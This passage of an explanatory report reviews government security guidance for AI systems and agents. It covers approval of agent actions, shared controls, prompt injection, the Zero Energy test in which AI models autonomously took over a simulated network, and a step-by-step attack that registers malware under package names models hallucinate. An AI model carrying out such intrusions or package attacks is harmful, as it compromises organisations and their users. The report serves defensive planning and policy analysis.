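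Requiring a person to approve every action would reduce that danger, but it would also sacrifice much of the speed that makes the agent useful. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would let the insurer require approval for only some of them. An agent could disconnect a suspicious laptop without approval, because staff can reconnect it within minutes if the alarm was false. A person would have to approve deleting accounts or wiping a server. Even a reversible action needs a limit on how often the agent may take it, since an attacker who could trigger false alarms might otherwise get it to disconnect every laptop in the company.

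## Whether ordinary cyber security is enough

The agencies deliberately reuse many long-established controls for AI agents, such as narrow permissions and detailed logs. In the May 2026 agent guide, ASD's ACSC and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to secure them within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. NSA and its partners took the same view two years earlier in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which describes AI systems as software systems.

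The argument, pieced together from several documents, is that an AI system relies on ordinary servers, networks and logins. Someone who wants the insurer's model weights will usually have to get past the same defences as someone who wants its payroll. The insurer already has staff and procedures for those defences, so it should make sure the defences work and cover the AI system, then add measures against threats that only AI systems face.

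The NSA and its partners want the person accountable for an organisation's cyber security to be accountable for its AI systems too. If an insurer's pricing department installs a model itself, for example, it should confirm with the IT department that the servers meet the company's usual standards.

### The controls the documents share

Seven familiar controls recur in the documents. The table shows how three of the guides apply them.

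| Control | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) | Agent guide (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | For AI systems and stores of training data | For all access, with special workstations for administrators | Strong authentication, with separate cryptographic keys for each agent |
| Least privilege | Few accounts with access, disabled when inactive | Access according to a person's role or other attributes | Minimum access, which expires when the job is done |
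| Logging | Inputs, outputs, logins and network activity | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors | Tool use, changes of privilege and decisions |
| Backups | The model and its training data | Copies that nobody can alter, and a quick return to the last good version | A return to known good behaviour |
| Patching | Left to national security frameworks | Software and hardware | Outside components kept up to date |
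| Segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder cannot move freely) | Left to national security frameworks | Models in isolated environments, weights in a restricted zone | High-risk agents kept apart from other systems |
| Incident plans | A plan that covers AI and assigns roles | A way to cut all incoming connections in a major incident | Tested procedures for a compromised agent |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a kind that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, because an intruder could poison the system's data or steal the model. An AI agent can't press a button on a security key, so the agent guide relies on cryptographic keys instead. The agencies admit in the guide that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents.

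Patching also works differently when the software is a model. A security update for a web server normally alters a small part of the program, and its other functions should work as before, but a new version of a model may answer any question differently. NSA and its partners therefore want organisations to repeat the full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before deploying a new version. An insurer might install a server update the same day but need a week to test a new quoting model.

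### Attacks that need no break-in

The familiar controls work best against attackers who have to break in. An outsider normally needs a stolen login or a flaw in the insurer's software to copy its weights or alter its claims records. Multi-factor authentication and patching make both harder to use. If the outsider gets in anyway, segmentation may keep the weights out of reach.

Other attackers use an AI system as its owner intended. A competitor can ask the insurer's website for thousands of quotes and use them to imitate the model. A customer can send a letter that contains instructions for the model. Someone can plant false text on a web page that a developer later downloads for training. None of these people needs a stolen password, so stronger logins do not stop them.

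Some older controls still limit the damage. An assistant that can read only one customer's file can't disclose the others, however persuasive the letter is. The insurer may also spot the competitor's unusual requests in its logs. But it also needs measures that ordinary security doesn't include, such as checking where a model's training data came from.

ASD's ACSC and its partners say only that AI systems face "many of the same threats" as other IT, and they give no figures on how attackers reach AI systems. The documents do not establish that most attacks on AI come through ordinary IT, though this is plausible.

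The comparison with software is also less helpful once someone has found a problem. NSA and its partners write that models are software and, like all software, may have vulnerabilities. Programmers can usually fix a vulnerability by correcting the code, but a backdoor spread across a model's weights has no faulty line to correct, and prompt injection exploits the way language models normally work.

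ASD's ACSC and its partners partly acknowledge this in the agent guide. They say that analysing an agent's components one by one is not enough, because risks often come from how the components interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology teaches for both safety and security. The insurer would start from an outcome it can't accept, such as paying a stranger, and work back through the interactions that could lead to it. This might reveal a danger even if the model, the payment system and the approval form each work as designed.

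### Familiar weaknesses, faster attackers

Attacks on ordinary networks provide the strongest recent evidence for the familiar controls. On 24 November 2026, the UK NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents search an organisation's internet-facing services for weaknesses and try to exploit them in quick succession. Some victims' services went down, and intruders got into other victims' systems.

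The centre found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The agents used common tools that a typical attacker could already have used. Only their speed, persistence and low cost were new. The centre concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The finding supports the claim that the familiar controls work against automated attackers, but these attacks were against ordinary IT, so it does not show that the controls are enough to protect an AI system. It may also overstate how well they work, because the centre can report only on attacks that somebody noticed. Attackers' current tools are easy to detect, but a quieter attack through an unknown flaw might never have been reported to the centre.

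A control can prevent an attack only if it is already in place. According to the centre, attackers can now find within minutes a forgotten digital key or an unprotected API that might once have stayed hidden for years. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, warned in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) that the volume, intensity and duration of such attacks could overwhelm organisations without strong operational discipline. Two weeks earlier, he had called the flaws that the agents were finding "low sophistication and well understood".

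### The Zero Energy test

One week after the centre's November report, the UK AI Security Institute published a result that makes it harder to be confident in familiar controls. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which followed many recommended defensive practices. The UK NCSC reviewed the design. The institute had planted a route for the models to find in earlier tests, but did not in this one.

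Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the following results for the three OpenAI models tested:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Besides trying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests. The weaknesses in the November attacks, by contrast, were all familiar.

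Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be, or at least different from one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no login details.
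- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

The extra access matters most for judging whether ordinary defences hold. The institute says the models in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

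It does show that a well-secured network may not stop a capable model that is already inside. NSA and its partners advise organisations to plan for this by taking a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that a breach is inevitable or has already happened, and by preparing to detect and contain it quickly. Zero Energy had nobody to detect or contain a breach. The result is evidence against relying on prevention alone, which the agencies do not recommend either.

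Speed still matters. If the insurer's security staff worked only office hours, an attack lasting the median 15.4 hours could begin after they left at six in the evening and finish around the time they returned at nine the next morning.

The UK NCSC responded the day the institute published its results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can already break into every well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks. It considered companies that fall short of Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security scheme, particularly exposed. It also expected openly available models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would not constrain anyone using them.

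The centre's advice was still mostly familiar: take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, remove old ones that nobody can patch, and strengthen logins. But it now wants internet-facing systems updated within hours rather than days. The two findings are compatible if the familiar controls are still necessary but must be applied much faster and more completely than before. This also affects the insurer's AI, because its weights and claims records are on the same network as everything else.

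### Errors without an attacker

A model can produce false information even if nobody can break into its network. As CISA (2024) noted, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* counts hallucination as a threat, and it also recommends that organisations check for data drift.

The guide's case study is a 2023 New York legal brief that cited invented court cases. The lawyer who used ChatGPT for the brief admitted in an affidavit to not knowing that the chatbot's content could be false. According to The Open University, the case was an aviation injury claim, and the lawyer was later fined $5,000.

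The warning did not prevent later incidents. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which counsel cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for this, and another $2,500 each on counsel and the defendant for a frivolous appeal. In another case, a judge responded to an attorney's repeated errors with a default judgment, which decides a case against a party without a trial.

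Calling such errors a security threat probably doesn't help. No firewall would have stopped them, but the lawyers could have found them by looking up the cases. The bar association treats checking every citation as an old professional duty. An organisation that gives this duty to its security team because a security guide mentions hallucination may be giving it to people who know nothing about law.

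The case for the wider meaning of security is stronger when an error can cause physical harm. The December 2025 principles on operational technology cover such situations. Suppose a water company uses a model to recommend how much chlorine to add. Too much chlorine is dangerous whether an attacker changed the model, a sensor drifted or the model made a mistake. A separate device that blocks any dose above a fixed limit protects the public in all three cases.

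The principles call for this kind of fail-safe design. The agencies also advise against leaving safety decisions to language models and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A plant that nobody can run by hand is also less able to recover from an attack, though an engineer concerned only with attackers might overlook the loss of these skills.

Invented software packages are a harder case to classify. Programmers often download ready-made packages by name from public collections such as PyPI. A language model writing a program may name a plausible package that doesn't exist. At first this is only a nuisance, because the download fails. But an attacker can turn the mistake into an attack:

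1. The attacker asks a popular model to write many programs and notes which invented names come up repeatedly.
2. The attacker publishes malware in the public collection under one of those names.
3. A programmer elsewhere asks the model for similar code and gets the same name.
4. The programmer downloads the package, which now exists, and runs the malware.

The attacker does not need to break into the programmer's company, the model or the public collection. A record of who published the package would not help, because the attacker did publish it. Checking that the package exists stops working once the attacker has registered the name.

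In the agent guide, ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about look-alike tools and about agents that load new packages while they run. They discuss hallucination separately and do not connect it with these attacks. They do recommend the most useful defence, letting agents use only components on an approved list. A package name that an agent hallucinated would not be on the list, even if someone had registered it.

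This case supports treating some hallucinations as a security matter. A quality tester might ignore an invented package because the failed download does no harm, but a security specialist would ask who could register the name. The right response depends on what the organisation does with the output. An invented court case needs a lawyer to check it, but output that a computer will install or act on also needs security controls.

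### What force the advice has

None of the joint documents is binding. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, published by ASD's ACSC and its partners in 2024, noted that few regulations existed to ensure that AI systems were secure, and gave this as a reason for organisations to weigh the risks themselves. Parts of the advice can still become compulsory or auditable if a contract, a standard or a government's own rules include them.

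Australia's Information Security Manual is a framework that any organisation can apply, but government policy requires federal departments to apply it, and assessors check systems against its controls. Its September 2026 control on human approval is close to what the agent guide recommended in May. A private insurer is free to ignore both documents, but a department that doesn't follow the manual should expect to explain why.

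In Europe, the guidance has helped shape a technical standard. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* informed a voluntary UK government code of practice, which led to the baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The agent guide includes these requirements in its reading list. The ETSI standard is also voluntary, but because it contains requirements rather than advice to "consider" something, it is much easier for a customer to name it in a contract and for an auditor to check whether a supplier complies.

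The Asian signatories have not made the joint guidance compulsory for companies. Singapore's own guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on some AI businesses but does not turn the joint guidance into law. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI sets out principles and responsibilities but does not penalise companies that fall short.

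The documents may have some indirect legal force in the United States. Open Legal Blog Archive (2025) suggests that *AI Data Security* provides minimum security standards that could apply in later litigation and matter in drafting contracts. If the insurer lost customers' data, for example, the customers' lawyers might use the document to argue that the insurer had neglected reasonable precautions. This is a prediction, however, and a judge would not have to accept best practices as a legal minimum. The agencies themselves say that not all of their advice suits every organisation.

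No one appears to have published a survey of how many organisations follow the documents. There are signs of interest. For example, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarised *AI Data Security* in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), but this doesn't show that anyone has acted on the advice.

Uptake would also be hard to measure. Many organisations use multi-factor authentication and keep backups for reasons unrelated to AI, so a survey could find these controls almost everywhere even if the guidance had no effect. A better survey would ask about measures that organisations would be unlikely to take without the guidance, such as keeping a register of approved models or checking the source of training data.

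### Too much advice and too little order

The documents' advice is easier to agree with than to carry out. The agent guide contains more than 100 recommended practices. ASD's ACSC and its partners group them by stage and say whether each group is mainly for developers, vendors or operators, but do not rank them by importance. Some are specific, such as denying agents write access to their logs. Others, such as training the organisation to build "AI literacy", give almost no detail on how to do it.

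*Deploying AI Systems Securely* ends with a shorter list of particularly important measures, but these are also broad and unranked. They include hardening the IT environment, validating the AI system and enforcing strict access controls. NSA and its partners add that organisations need comprehensive measures against every relevant kind of attack to avoid significant gaps. That may be true, but it doesn't help an IT manager who can afford only three new measures this year decide which to choose.

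The agencies say that priorities depend on the organisation. NSA and its partners expect readers to adapt the advice to how they use AI and who might attack them. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to weigh an AI system's benefits and risks in their own context. A frontier AI company might start by protecting its model weights, while an insurer that only uses a vendor's chatbot might start by setting rules on what its staff may enter.

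This is a good reason not to publish one ranking for everyone, but the agencies could still publish several. They could describe a few typical organisations and list the first five measures for each, much as RAND sorted its security levels by type of attacker. The UK NCSC has shown that ranking is possible for ordinary IT. In its December 2026 response to the Zero Energy test, it told organisations to start with systems connected to the internet, then deal with old systems, and then strengthen the rest.

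Without such a ranking, the organisations that most need help are probably the least able to use the advice. To set its own priorities, an organisation needs someone who understands both its business and attacks on AI. A large bank may employ such a person, but a small insurance broker probably does not.
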